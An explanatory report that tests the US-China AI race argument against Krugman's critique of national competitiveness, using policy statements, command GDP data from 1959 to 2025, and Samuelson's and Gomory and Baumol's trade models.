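# Does the case for an international AI race survive the economic critique of competitiveness?

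## What the AI race argument claims

The AI race argument is that a country must develop artificial intelligence faster than its rivals because coming second would do it serious harm. American politicians and technology executives make it most often, and the rival they mean is nearly always China. Over the past decade it has influenced US policy on computer chips, data centres, regulation and military spending. It conflicts with an older view held by trade economists, of whom Paul Krugman is the best known, that nations do not compete with one another in the way companies do.

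In January 2026 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers made a historical version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*. The council recalled that most economies grew at a similarly slow pace for centuries, until the Industrial Revolution let the industrialising countries pull away from the rest. It asked whether AI would bring a second divergence, and wrote that the Trump administration was laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance". It gathered estimates of what AI might add to GDP, the yearly value of what a country produces, ranging from about 1 per cent to more than 45 per cent. Most of the estimates describe a one-off rise in the level of GDP, typically over ten years, and the highest of these is 20 to 45 per cent. The figure at the top of the range is instead an annual growth rate of 45 per cent, from a 2001 model by the economist Robin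 Hanson in which machines do every human task. The council left artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people, largely outside its analysis.

The other major official statement centres on AGI. Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to watch how trade with China affects national security. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, modelled on the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The commission wanted multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a defence rating that would give their supplies national priority. All 12 members voted for the report. They reasoned that whichever country gains a lead in key technologies will "tip the balance of power in its favor" and collect economic benefits far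 into the century. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be "the first mover".

Donald Trump has made the same point more briefly. In a July 2025 quote that the White House circulated, he said that "America is the country that started the AI race" and declared that America would win it. His administration published *America's AI Action Plan* the same day. According to the plan's opening, which the think tank CNAS annotated in *Noteworthy* (2025), whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap "broad economic and military benefits". The administration promises on the plan's official website that victory will bring "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative in a statement that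 Global Government Forum quoted in *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'*.

Trump kept to this line in July 2026, telling CNBC, "I really think whoever's number one is going to really win the race," according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). In September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Trump answered a day later that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it there, "because whoever wins AI wins". AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) also quotes the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, who accepted "some guardrails" but warned that losing the edge to China would be "a national security threat". Nine days after that exchange, Trump told the United Nations that his country would keep racing, as Datoc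 reported in *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (2026). According to Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026), he also said that American documents would from now on call the technology "super intelligence".

### How the narrative grew

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces the race narrative to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles noticed immediately. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over user data, warned that restricting innovation in areas like facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. Defence contractors used the same warning to argue for military spending. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House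 subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022.

The idea of what winning means has changed since then. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, and after ChatGPT appeared the following month, its officials grew increasingly concerned with AGI. Many in Washington came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever reached it first. On that view, the United States wins by reaching AGI before China, and withholding chips helps. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is close. David Sacks, as White House AI czar, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", and on that view, selling chips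 abroad helps. Among companies, Anthropic asked for tighter controls, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, called controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology.

Companies also used the race argument against regulation at home. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website telling Californians that a state bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of requests ranging from faster data-centre construction to looser copyright rules. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collected praise for the plan from industry bodies, one of which foresaw "a new era of prosperity and strength". Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called the plan "incredibly important" in Fox Business' *America 'going to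 win' AI race against China, Trump declares*. In August 2026 Zuckerberg was still asking for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites his words alongside Trump's as evidence that the narrative has taken hold.

Transformer's article is a history of the race argument written by an opponent. It concludes that the race is overstated, and the publication's main funder also paid for some of the think tanks in the story. But most of the statements and contracts it lists are public, and they show that many of the loudest advocates stood to gain from the argument. That is a reason to check the argument's premises carefully, but it has little bearing on whether they are true. Transformer also acknowledges that some of the advocates are sincere.

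### The argument in premises

Few of its holders set the argument out in full. Written down, it comes to this:

1. AI confers a large prize.
2. The prize goes to the country that leads in AI.
3. A rival's lead would do us serious harm.
4. Developing AI faster secures the lead.
5. Therefore we must develop AI faster than our rivals.

The first premise depends on the forecast. The lowest estimate in the Council of Economic Advisers' collection, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, is that AI will add 0.9 to 1.6 per cent to American GDP over ten years, which would hardly start a second Great Divergence.

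The argument depends more than it seems to on its second premise, that the prize goes to the leader. The Council of Economic Advisers wrote in its conclusion that AI could greatly raise the GDP of countries that "embrace it". This is a claim about adoption, the use of AI by a country's own firms and public bodies, whoever built it. A country can adopt a technology it did not invent, as most countries did with electricity, so evidence that AI makes its users richer is not by itself evidence that the prize goes to the leader.

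Premise 3, that a rival's lead harms a country, needs separate support. If my neighbour wins the lottery, I don't get the prize, but I am no poorer. Anyone defending the premise has to explain what the rival would take away or be able to do. Johnson's explanation is national security, while the claim "Whoever wins AI wins" includes none.

The fourth premise is that speed produces a lead and that the lead lasts long enough to matter. How long is enough depends on what happens during the lead. The council reported a Microsoft figure that is awkward for this premise. Only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and the one furthest behind, Israel, trailed the United States by 11 months.

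Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion needs a further assumption, that racing is less bad than losing. Rendall and colleagues reject this assumption, arguing that a country that races may be overtaken anyway, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI it builds.

One version of the argument links the premises closely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert writing, calls it the "dominance doctrine". Its holders expect AI systems to take over AI research. The pace of a country's progress would then depend on how good its best systems already are, so the leader's advantage would grow faster and faster. The leader would use its systems to design weapons and defences that rivals cannot match, until it could disarm them easily. If all this is right, a few months' lead is enough to make premises 2 and 3 true. The doctrine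 also assumes that developers can keep such systems under control.

### Six prizes under one word

Much of the argument's reach comes from the word "prize", which covers at least six things.

| Prize | What the leader would gain | Where the claim appears |
|---|---|---|
| Living standards | Higher incomes and better services for its own people | "Human flourishing" in *America's AI Action Plan* |
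| Profits | Sales abroad, and rents: profit beyond what would keep capital and labour in the industry | Sacks's world running on American technology |
| A compounding economic lead | Growth that feeds on itself until rivals can no longer catch up | The second Great Divergence, in its strong form |
| Relative power | A larger share of the world's output and influence than the rival has | The "balance of power" in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's report |
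| Leverage over dependent countries | The ability to withhold chips, models or services from countries that rely on them | The same commission's worry about "dependence and economic leverage" |
| Military advantage | The ability to defeat or coerce rivals | The dominance doctrine |

A country can win one of these without winning the others. The United States accounted for only 19 per cent of traffic to ChatGPT in the council's figures, and Israel and Singapore used Anthropic's Claude most per head. In those cases the profits go to American companies, while much of the benefit to living standards goes to users abroad. If those users come to rely on the service, the United States may also gain leverage.

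It is also easy to confuse claims about one prize with claims about another. Amadori and colleagues cite an Anthropic pitch to investors, which forecast that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". That forecast is about companies, and applying it to nations requires a separate argument.

### The economic vocabulary

Trump opened the speech in which he promised to win the AI race by talking about trade deals. According to Roll Call's transcript, *Donald Trump Delivers an AI Policy Speech and Signs Executive Orders* (2025), he said that after the agreement with Japan "their stock market went up and our stock market went up", and that a deal with Britain was "very good" for everybody. Economists would call the deals, as he described them, positive-sum, because both sides gain, whereas a race that only one country can win is zero-sum.

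A situation is zero-sum when one side's gain equals the other's loss. When friends play poker for money, for example, their winnings and losses cancel out. A situation is positive-sum when both sides can gain, as when one neighbour lends a ladder and borrows a drill, so neither has to buy both.

Absolute gain is how much better off someone is than before, and relative gain compares that with someone else's gain. If an employee's salary rises from £30,000 to £33,000 while a colleague's rises from £30,000 to £36,000, the employee has gained £3,000 in absolute terms but fallen £3,000 behind the colleague. Only the absolute gain matters for buying groceries, but the relative position also matters if the two bid against each other for the same house.

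A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if making it means giving up less of other goods than a trading partner would. For example, Ana cooks a dinner in 30 minutes and cleans a room in 40, while her flatmate Ben needs 90 minutes for a dinner and 60 for a room. In the time Ana takes to clean a room, she could cook one and a third dinners. Ben could cook only two thirds of a dinner in the time he takes, so he has the comparative advantage in cleaning. If each does one dinner and one room, Ana works 70 minutes and Ben 150. If Ana cooks both dinners and Ben cleans both rooms, she works 60 minutes and he works 120. Dividing the work this way saves Ana 10 minutes and Ben 30, even though Ben is slower at both tasks.

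How the partners divide such a saving depends on the rate at which they swap goods. For countries, this rate is the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports divided by the price of its imports. A smallholder who sells eggs at £2 a box and buys bread at £2 a loaf has terms of trade of 1. If eggs rise to £3, the terms of trade rise to 1.5, so each box buys a loaf and a half. If a neighbour starts keeping hens and the price of eggs falls, the smallholder is worse off, even though nobody has taken anything away. Trade can therefore benefit both partners while a change in one still hurts the other.

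### Race, arms race and commercial rivalry

In an ordinary race, the runners know where the finish line is, the order of arrival decides who wins, and everyone can stop afterwards. The American and Soviet contest to land people on the Moon came close to this. An arms race has no finish line. Each state builds weapons because the other does, the balance between them is what matters, and both can end up poorer and less safe than when they started. States can at least count missiles and planes. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Commercial rivalry differs from both kinds of race. Car makers compete for customers year after year, several can make money at the same time, and their competition lowers prices for people who have no stake in who wins.

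Advocates of the AI race draw on all three. The commission's AGI programme assumes a finish line, and the dominance doctrine gives a reason why crossing it first would be decisive. The contractors who asked for a bigger Pentagon budget described an arms race. Sacks's version is a contest for market share, won by whoever's technology the world runs on. The Action Plan opens by comparing the contest to the space race but measures victory by the size of an ecosystem, and a country that has the largest one year can lose that lead the next.

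## Why economists deny that nations compete as firms do

Around 1990, well before anyone worried about Chinese AI, Americans feared losing a race to Japan. The economist Lester Thurow wrote a best-seller, *Head to Head*, with "the decisive war of the century has begun" on its jacket, and Bill Clinton described each nation as "like a big corporation competing in the global marketplace". Krugman's *Competitiveness*, a 1994 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, attacked that picture. Krugman used "competitiveness" to mean the idea that a nation's prosperity depends on outperforming other nations in world markets. He treated this idea as a hypothesis that anyone could check against published data, and he concluded that it was "flatly wrong".

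### Countries have no bottom line

A company that cannot pay its workers, suppliers and lenders goes out of business. When people call a company uncompetitive, they mean that this will happen unless it improves. Countries don't go out of business, even if their citizens are unhappy with slow growth, so Krugman found no definite meaning for "uncompetitive" when applied to a country.

The obvious substitute is the trade balance, exports minus imports, but Krugman used Mexico to show that it can be misleading. In the 1980s foreign investors stopped lending to Mexico, which then had to export far more than it imported to pay the interest on its debts. After 1990 the investors came back and Mexico ran large trade deficits. By this measure, Mexico was highly competitive during its debt crisis and became less competitive as it recovered.

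Laura Tyson, who chaired Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, had offered a more careful definition. A country is competitive, she wrote, if its goods meet the test of international competition while its citizens enjoy a rising and sustainable standard of living. Krugman applied this definition to a country with very little trade, such as the United States in the 1950s. It can balance its trade by letting its exchange rate adjust, and this barely affects living standards because people buy few imports. Living standards then rise with the country's own productivity, the amount a worker produces in an hour, even if productivity is rising faster abroad, so "competitiveness" is just another word for productivity there. In a later review of the debate, Cellini and Soci agreed with Krugman that the concept has no well-defined meaning, and added that no indicator measures it unambiguously.

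### Customers, suppliers and the home market

Countries trade much more now than in the 1950s, so Krugman needed further premises. He pointed out that Coca-Cola and Pepsi are almost pure rivals. Hardly any of Coca-Cola's sales go to Pepsi's workers, and Coca-Cola's workers buy hardly any Pepsi products, so one company tends to succeed at the other's expense. The big industrial countries also sell competing products, but they are each other's main export markets and main suppliers of useful imports. If Europe does well, Europeans buy more from America and sell it better or cheaper goods. When productivity rises in Japan, the main result is higher Japanese wages. American and European wages are in principle at least as likely to rise as fall, and Krugman thought that in practice they barely moved.

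Large countries also produce mostly for themselves. American exports were then about 10 per cent of the economy's output, so Americans used nearly 90 per cent of what they produced. General Motors, by contrast, sold almost everything it made to people who did not work there. The American export share has hardly changed since. Exports were about $2.57 trillion in 2024, roughly 11 per cent of GDP on the same price basis, according to DBnomics' *Exports of goods and services, command basis*.

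Krugman concluded that living standards in a large economy depend overwhelmingly on its own productivity. He thought this claim needed evidence as well as logic, because a country's productivity might rise steadily while it could sell its exports only by repeatedly cutting their prices. Its terms of trade would then worsen, and its people could end up poorer even as they produced more. In that case competitiveness really would be about international competition, so Krugman checked the data to see whether this had happened.

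### The command GNP test

His test compares two official measures of the American economy. Real GNP, which is gross national product adjusted for inflation, measures the volume of goods and services a country produces. Command GNP measures the volume that this output can buy. Statisticians calculated it by dividing export earnings by the price of imports, whereas real GNP divides them by the price of exports.

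If a country produces 100 crates of goods a year, keeps 90 and trades the other 10 for foreign crates, one for one, its real GNP and command GNP are both 100. If the price of foreign crates then doubles, real GNP stays at 100 because the country still produces as much, but its 10 exported crates now buy only 5, so command GNP falls to 95. This loss of 5 through the terms of trade is small, even though the price doubled, because the country trades only a tenth of what it makes.

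From 1959 to 1973, when American living standards rose quickly, real GNP per hour worked grew by 1.85 per cent a year and command GNP per hour, which measures purchasing power, grew by 1.87 per cent. From 1973 to 1990, when living standards stagnated, the rates were 0.73 and 0.65 per cent. Foreign trade therefore reduced growth in purchasing power by 0.08 percentage points a year in the second period, too little to explain the stagnation. Between the two periods, growth in purchasing power fell by 1.22 points and growth in output fell by 1.12. Krugman attributed 91 per cent of the slowdown to domestic productivity, and reported similar results for Japan and the European Community.

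### The same test with data to 2025

Krugman's figures end before most of China's rise as an exporter, which makes it worth repeating the exercise. The government now publishes the two measures for GDP instead of GNP. According to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Command-basis real gross domestic product*, American purchasing power rose from $9,918 billion in 1990 to $24,189 billion in 2025, both in 2017 dollars. It therefore multiplied by 2.439. Output, in the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)*, went from 51.270 to 121.611, which is a multiple of 2.372. To get yearly rates over 35 years, take the 35th root of each multiple and subtract one:

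- purchasing power: 2.439^(1/35) − 1 = 2.58 per cent a year
- output: 2.372^(1/35) − 1 = 2.50 per cent a year

The same steps for Krugman's two periods complete the comparison.

| Period | Output, growth per year | Purchasing power, growth per year | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–1973 | 4.24% | 4.22% | −0.02 |
| 1973–1990 | 2.98% | 2.84% | −0.14 |
| 1990–2025 | 2.50% | 2.58% | +0.08 |

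Since 1990, what Americans can buy has grown slightly faster than what they make. Over the whole 66 years, output grew 6.99-fold and purchasing power 7.01-fold.

The rates are higher than Krugman's mainly because they cover the whole economy, while his were per hour worked. Per-hour rates can be calculated up to 2022, the last year in the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Hours worked by full-time and part-time employees*. Output per hour grew by 2.15 per cent a year in the first period and 1.37 in the second, while purchasing power per hour grew by 2.13 and 1.23. From 1990 to 2022, output per hour grew by about 1.6 per cent a year and purchasing power per hour by about 1.7. Dividing by hours lowers both rates but hardly changes the gap between them. On these newer figures, domestic productivity accounts for 87 per cent of the slowdown in purchasing power after 1973, a little less than Krugman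 found. Statisticians also now use a slightly different method, dividing both exports and imports by the average price of everything Americans buy, according to the bureau's *Command-basis gross domestic product*.

The choice of years matters a little. Between 1990 and 2008, purchasing power grew by 2.85 per cent a year and output by 2.89 per cent, so all the net gain since 1990 came after 2008. Between 1973 and 1980, a period with two oil shocks, purchasing power fell 3 per cent relative to output. It recovered part of that loss in the 1980s, when Americans were most alarmed about Japan.

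The test has two weaknesses. First, it measures a net effect, so it can miss losses from competition with one country if cheap imports from another offset them. Second, it would miss the damage if losing an advanced industry to Japan had made American firms slower to invent things. Output and purchasing power would then have slowed together, with no gap between them, and the damage would have looked like a domestic productivity problem. Several of Krugman's critics had roughly this kind of damage in mind.

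### The replies

Foreign Affairs printed five replies, which the Council on Foreign Relations reprinted with the original essay in a reader, *Competitiveness* (Krugman, 1994). The replies were Clyde Prestowitz's "Playing to Win", Thurow's "Microchips, Not Potato Chips", Stephen Cohen's "Speaking Freely", the German politician Rudolf Scharping's "Rule-Based Competition" and Benn Steil's "Careless Arithmetic", whose title was a phrase Krugman had used about his opponents. Krugman answered them all in "Proving My Point".

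Thurow's title alludes to a familiar dispute about whether it matters what a country makes. Richard Darman, a White House official, had reportedly dismissed the idea that high technology was special. An article in The American Prospect (1992) conceded that a dollar's worth of potato chips does as much for the trade balance as a dollar's worth of silicon chips. But it argued that silicon chips do more for growth, because a quarter to a half of all growth comes from advances in technical know-how. Thurow wrote in MIT News' *Thurow cites need for long-term perspective on R&D* that the fastest-growing industries are "man-made brain power industries" that could be located anywhere, whereas cotton grew in the American South because of the climate.

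Critics could also cite Krugman's own academic work, which explained much of modern trade by economies of scale or by "shifting leads in close technological races", according to another article in The American Prospect, and accepted that a country can sometimes create a comparative advantage. That work seems much closer to the race argument than to his 1994 essay. In The New York Review of Books, a reviewer of Krugman's book *Peddling Prosperity* made the milder objection that the word "competitiveness" still has a use. Foreign barriers against American goods lower American living standards somewhat, the reviewer argued, so removing them is worthwhile, even if training, research and investment matter more.

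Krugman used Thurow's own numbers to answer his claim that trade deficits had caused a 6 per cent fall in American real wages. Thurow argued that the deficits had pushed a million people into services from manufacturing jobs that paid 30 per cent more. But a million people were less than 1 per cent of American workers. Even if every one lost the whole 30 per cent premium, the average wage would fall by less than 0.3 per cent, about a twentieth of the fall Thurow wanted to explain. Krugman and Lawrence (1994), in *Trade, Jobs and Wages*, likewise looked for domestic causes of stagnant wages.

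Krugman was equally sceptical about "high-value" industries. Ira Magaziner and Robert Reich, both influential in Clinton's administration, had urged the country to move into industries with high value added per worker, by which they apparently meant high technology. Krugman found that in 1988 cigarette makers had the highest value added per worker, at $488,000, followed by oil refiners at $283,000. Electronics was at $64,000, just below the manufacturing average of $66,000. Value added per worker is high mostly in industries that use expensive machinery, because the machinery has to earn a return.

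Krugman (1996), in *Making Sense of the Competitiveness Debate*, dealt with the harder objection, the one drawn from his own research. He sorted the participants into four types:

- The Mercantilist thinks that countries compete as companies do and that trade is for creating export jobs.
- The Classicist replies with comparative advantage. Exports are the price a country pays for its imports, and it always has a comparative advantage in something.
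- The Strategist knows all this but points to industries like aircraft, where only a few producers can survive, and wants the government to back national firms.
- The Realist, which is how Krugman described himself, accepts the Strategist's theory and doubts that governments can do much good with it.

The car industry shows how a single industry differs from a whole economy. One of America's best-known intellectuals, whom Krugman did not name, had told him that foreigners learned to make better and cheaper cars, that Americans lost hundreds of thousands of jobs, and that the whole economy was going the same way. Krugman agreed about cars but not about the whole economy. An industry can shrink because foreigners improve, but in the economy as a whole, wages, prices and demand all adjust. Foreigners who produce more also earn and spend more, so countries are not dividing up a world market of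 fixed size.

Krugman answered the Strategist with a failed forecast and a calculation. Around 1989 the accepted view was that memory chips drove progress in all semiconductors, and that fewer firms survived each new generation of memory chips. Japanese firms would therefore monopolise memory and dominate the entire industry. Instead American firms increased their lead in specialised chips, while new Asian producers and returning American ones challenged the Japanese in memory. The calculation assumed that Japan gave American negotiators everything they asked for, which officials thought might add $20 billion a year to American exports. At $80,000 of value added per worker, that would support 250,000 high-technology jobs. Such jobs paid about $6,000 more than comparable work, so wages would rise by $1.5 billion in total, which Krugman put at one-fortieth of 1 per cent of American GDP.

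The failed forecast is a good warning to anyone predicting permanent dominance in an industry, although it is one example and he picked it. The calculation is less conclusive because it includes only higher wages. It omits monopoly profits and any discoveries that spread from the favoured industry to the rest of the economy, which are the gains people most often claim for AI.

The quarrel resumed in 2011, after Krugman wrote in the New York Times that America was "in a mess because we had a financial crisis" and that its companies could compete perfectly well. *Krugman Flat Wrong that Competitiveness is a Myth* (2011), from the Washington think tank ITIF, replied that companies now shop around the world for places to put laboratories and factories, comparing skills, taxes, research funding and infrastructure, and that governments compete to offer the best combination. As proof that the United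 States was losing, ITIF cited a 32 per cent fall in manufacturing jobs over a decade, a yearly deficit of $200 billion in advanced technology goods, and a drop in the country's share of world exports from 17 to 11 per cent.

ITIF is right that places compete for laboratories, but most of its evidence is of a kind that Krugman had already rejected. A trade deficit is not the equivalent of a firm's bottom line, and a country's share of world exports falls whenever other countries' exports grow faster. According to the official series above, American output grew by 1.76 per cent a year from 2000 to 2010 and purchasing power by 1.72, so almost all of that decade's weakness came from slow growth in output. ITIF could answer that this is its complaint, because a country that attracts less innovation will produce less. The disagreement is then about what makes productivity grow, which the command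 GNP test cannot settle. Many of the problems ITIF raises, such as poor schools and a backlog of patents, would also be worth fixing if no other country were competing.

### The concession about status and power

Krugman's 1994 essay denied only that countries are in *economic* competition, and added that "there is always a rivalry for status and power". ITIF's quotation of him, that countries are not "to any important degree in competition with each other", lacks the word "economic". Krugman accepted that countries that grow faster rise in political rank, but he insisted on keeping this apart from living standards. Saying that Japanese growth lowers America's status is very different from saying that it makes Americans poorer, which is what those who preached competitiveness claimed.

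Krugman gave the point only two or three sentences because his subject was prosperity. It matters much more for the AI race, because many of the people who want to race say openly that their concern is power, or, in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's phrase, "the balance of power". Even in the 1990s, some writers on competitiveness put power first. In *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security*, Borrus and Zysman (1991) wanted to recast the whole debate as one about national security, because they expected failing technological leadership to "undermine the exercise of American power". The command GNP test has no bearing on that claim. If Japan's economy had doubled while America's stood still, the test might have shown no harm, but Japan would still have become much more powerful relative to the United States.

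### From AI companies to nations

Economists have begun to apply the old argument to the AI race. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay published at Cambridge in July, treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that raises productivity across the whole economy as electricity did. The essay attributes talk of an arms race partly to political and economic rivalry between the United States and China, and partly to competition among the leading AI companies, which are American and Chinese and are in something close to a zero-sum fight for market share. It calls projecting that fight onto nations "tempting, although misleading".

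The essay contains no new measurements, but its reasoning is easy to check with an example. Suppose a Chinese company offers a better and cheaper model, and American firms switch to it. The American company that loses their business counts only its own loss. But many of an AI company's customers are in the same country, so the effect on the United States includes the savings of every American firm that switched as well as the lost profits and wages. The country could gain or lose overall.

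Krugman's premise that rival nations are also each other's customers fits the AI race between the United States and China less well than it fitted the rivalries he wrote about. The United States, Europe and Japan were each other's best customers in 1994. Since October 2022, however, the United States has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, deliberately limiting trade between the two countries in the most valuable part of the AI business.

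For countries other than the United States and China, the Bennett School essay calls the arms race metaphor "actively harmful" because it reduces AI policy to picking a side. These countries would do better to find a place in international supply chains. About two-thirds of trade in manufactured goods is in components, and hardly any country makes everything that an AI industry needs. The essay still takes dependence on foreign suppliers seriously as a security problem. Its remedies include support for open-source models and government purchasing that favours domestic AI. Krugman's Realist would probably have had doubts about such purchasing.

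Krugman gave three reasons why the company metaphor appeals to people. First, it is exciting. A book saying that each economy will succeed or fail mostly by its own efforts would not have sold nearly as well as Thurow's. Second, it makes hard problems look easier, because subsidising high technology and being tough on Japan are simpler than raising the productivity of a whole workforce. Third, it is useful to politicians. Clinton presented painful spending cuts and tax rises as a way to make America competitive, when the real but dull case for them was that government borrowing used up money for investment.

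Some economists, including Krugman by his own admission, went along with the rhetoric of competitiveness because it helped to promote good policies. In the 1950s, exaggerated fear of the Soviet Union had similarly helped to win funding for motorways and science teaching, though also for bomb shelters. By 1994 Krugman thought the risks had become too great. He expected governments to waste money on favoured industries, and thought a country that believed it was losing would be tempted to close its borders to trade. He worried most that officials committed to a false doctrine would make worse decisions on subjects that had little to do with trade, such as health care.

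### Which claims the critique defeats

The critique refutes the claim that trade makes a large country substantially poorer simply because another country grows faster or leads in an advanced industry. People make this mistake when they argue that Chinese success with AI must lower American living standards because somebody has to lose, or when they treat an AI company's market share as a measure of national prosperity.

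This finding covers large economies in the recent past. A small country that exports half of what it makes is far more exposed to changes in its terms of trade. Krugman never said that foreign growth cannot hurt, and it does in some well-understood cases. US exports are 11 per cent of GDP, so a rival's AI would have to worsen the American terms of trade by a tenth to reduce Americans' purchasing power by about 1.1 per cent. That is a big shift in prices, and the loss would be about as large as the lowest forecast of what AI will add to American GDP over ten years.

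This argument does not apply to most of the other prizes in the AI race. Krugman's estimate of the gains from favoured industries left out monopoly profits, so it cannot show that AI profits are too small to compete for. His test takes domestic productivity growth as given, so it does not address the claim that a compounding lead might put one country's productivity permanently ahead. He conceded outright that countries compete for power. A government that cuts off chips or builds better weapons could also harm another country without affecting the price of its imports.

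## How one country's AI progress changes another's income

Krugman accepted that growth abroad can hurt a country in some cases. Paul Samuelson worked out the best-known case in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists Supporting Globalization* (2004). Progress in one country can permanently raise or lower another country's income, depending on which industry improves. In the early 2000s, many Americans feared that China and India were taking their jobs, and Samuelson called prominent economists "dead wrong" for assuring them that the winners from free trade always gain more than the losers lose.

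### Two countries and two goods

Samuelson's example has two countries, the United States and China, which this report calls Home and Abroad. Home has 100 workers, each of whom can make 2 units of good 1 or 0.5 units of good 2. Abroad has 1,000 workers, each of whom can make 0.05 units of good 1 or 0.2 units of good 2. Home's workers are therefore 40 times as productive as Abroad's in good 1 and 2.5 times as productive in good 2. Everyone spends half their income on each good. A country's real income is the geometric mean of the amounts it consumes of the two goods, which is the square root of their product.

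Without trade, each country puts half its workers on each good. Home makes 100 units of good 1 and 25 of good 2, so its real income is √(100 × 25) = 50. Abroad makes 25 units of good 1 and 100 of good 2, so its real income is also 50, but ten times as many people share it.

To make one more unit of good 2, Home has to give up 4 units of good 1, while Abroad gives up only a quarter of a unit, so Abroad has the comparative advantage in good 2. With trade, Home makes 200 of good 1, Abroad makes 200 of good 2, and they swap one for one. Each country then consumes 100 of each good and has a real income of 100, twice what it had without trade.

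Suppose Abroad then doubles its productivity in good 2, the good it exports. It makes 400 units, Home still makes 200 of good 1, and the price of good 2 halves. Home keeps 100 of good 1 and trades the other 100 for 200 of good 2. Both countries' real incomes rise to √(100 × 200) = 141, although Home's productivity hasn't changed. In Samuelson's own example, Abroad's productivity quadruples, which raises both incomes to 200. He added that if people want little more of good 2 as it gets cheaper, its price can fall so far that Abroad's invention makes Abroad poorer, while Home gains even more.

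Now suppose that Abroad instead improves at making good 1, Home's export, and its output of that good per worker rises from 0.05 to 0.8. Abroad now has to give up 4 units of good 1 for each unit of good 2, exactly as Home does. Neither country has a comparative advantage, so trade stops. Home loses all its gains from trade, and its real income falls back to 50. Abroad makes 400 units of good 1 and 100 of good 2, for a real income of 200. World income rises from 200 to 250.

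Home's workers are as productive as before and all still have jobs. But their wages buy less because Home's terms of trade have worsened, and it can no longer get good 2 cheaply from Abroad.

Samuelson admitted that his example was "overdramatic", because Abroad becomes 16 times better at making good 1. The same arithmetic gives Home's income for smaller and larger improvements.

| Abroad's output of good 1 per worker | Home's real income | Abroad's real income | World |
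|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.4 | 71 | 141 | 212 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| 1.6 | 71 | 283 | 354 |
| 3.2 | 100 | 400 | 500 |

At first Abroad's progress doesn't affect Home's income, because Abroad's workers still do better making good 2. Once their output of good 1 passes 0.2, some switch to making it, and Home has to pay more for good 2. Home's income is lowest when the two countries have the same relative strengths. If Abroad improves further, it specializes in good 1, Home switches to exporting good 2, and Home's income recovers.

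This challenges the idea that staying ahead keeps a country safe. At the worst point for Home, its workers are still 2.5 times as productive as Abroad's in both goods. Its income has fallen because Abroad has become too similar to be a useful trading partner. Home can still help itself by doubling its productivity in good 1 at that point, which restarts trade and returns its income to 100.

Samuelson's appendix has a more realistic version with a third good, which both countries make at first. When Abroad doubles its productivity in that good, Home stops making it and imports it all. Home's real income falls from 52.9 to 42.0, a loss of 20.6 per cent, although this time trade has increased. Closing the border would reduce Home's income further, to 33.3. Samuelson warned that a democracy defending itself against such losses may end up "gratuitously shooting itself in the foot". In an interview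 quoted in Econlib (2004), he called the usual defences of globalisation "much too simple", but said he was not trying to justify protection.

### Gomory and Baumol's zone of conflict

The mathematician Ralph Gomory, who had directed research at IBM, and the economist William Baumol had published a similar result in their 2000 book *Global Trade and Conflicting National Interests*. Unlike Samuelson's example, their models include industries in which large producers have lower costs. They explained their ideas alongside Samuelson at a 2006 conference, and the Wilson Center's *New Thinking in International Trade* records the discussion.

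In Gomory's example, England makes cloth and kippers and buys its wine from Portugal. Only the English eat kippers, and at first Portugal cannot ship them. Then the technology changes, and Portuguese workers start making kippers for the English market. The English pay the same for kippers and have as much cloth as before, but Portuguese wine becomes more expensive, so England is worse off. Baumol made the same point about China. When American companies move work there, Chinese wages rise, and so do the prices of the things Americans were already buying from China. Shoppers notice the cheap new import, but few connect it with the higher prices of the goods they already bought.

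Gomory and Baumol drew the general pattern as a graph. The horizontal axis shows one country's share of world exports, and a curve for each country shows how much it benefits from trade. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, but they peak at different shares. While a country's share is very small, both countries gain as it grows. Between the two peaks, any change in the shares helps one country and hurts the other.

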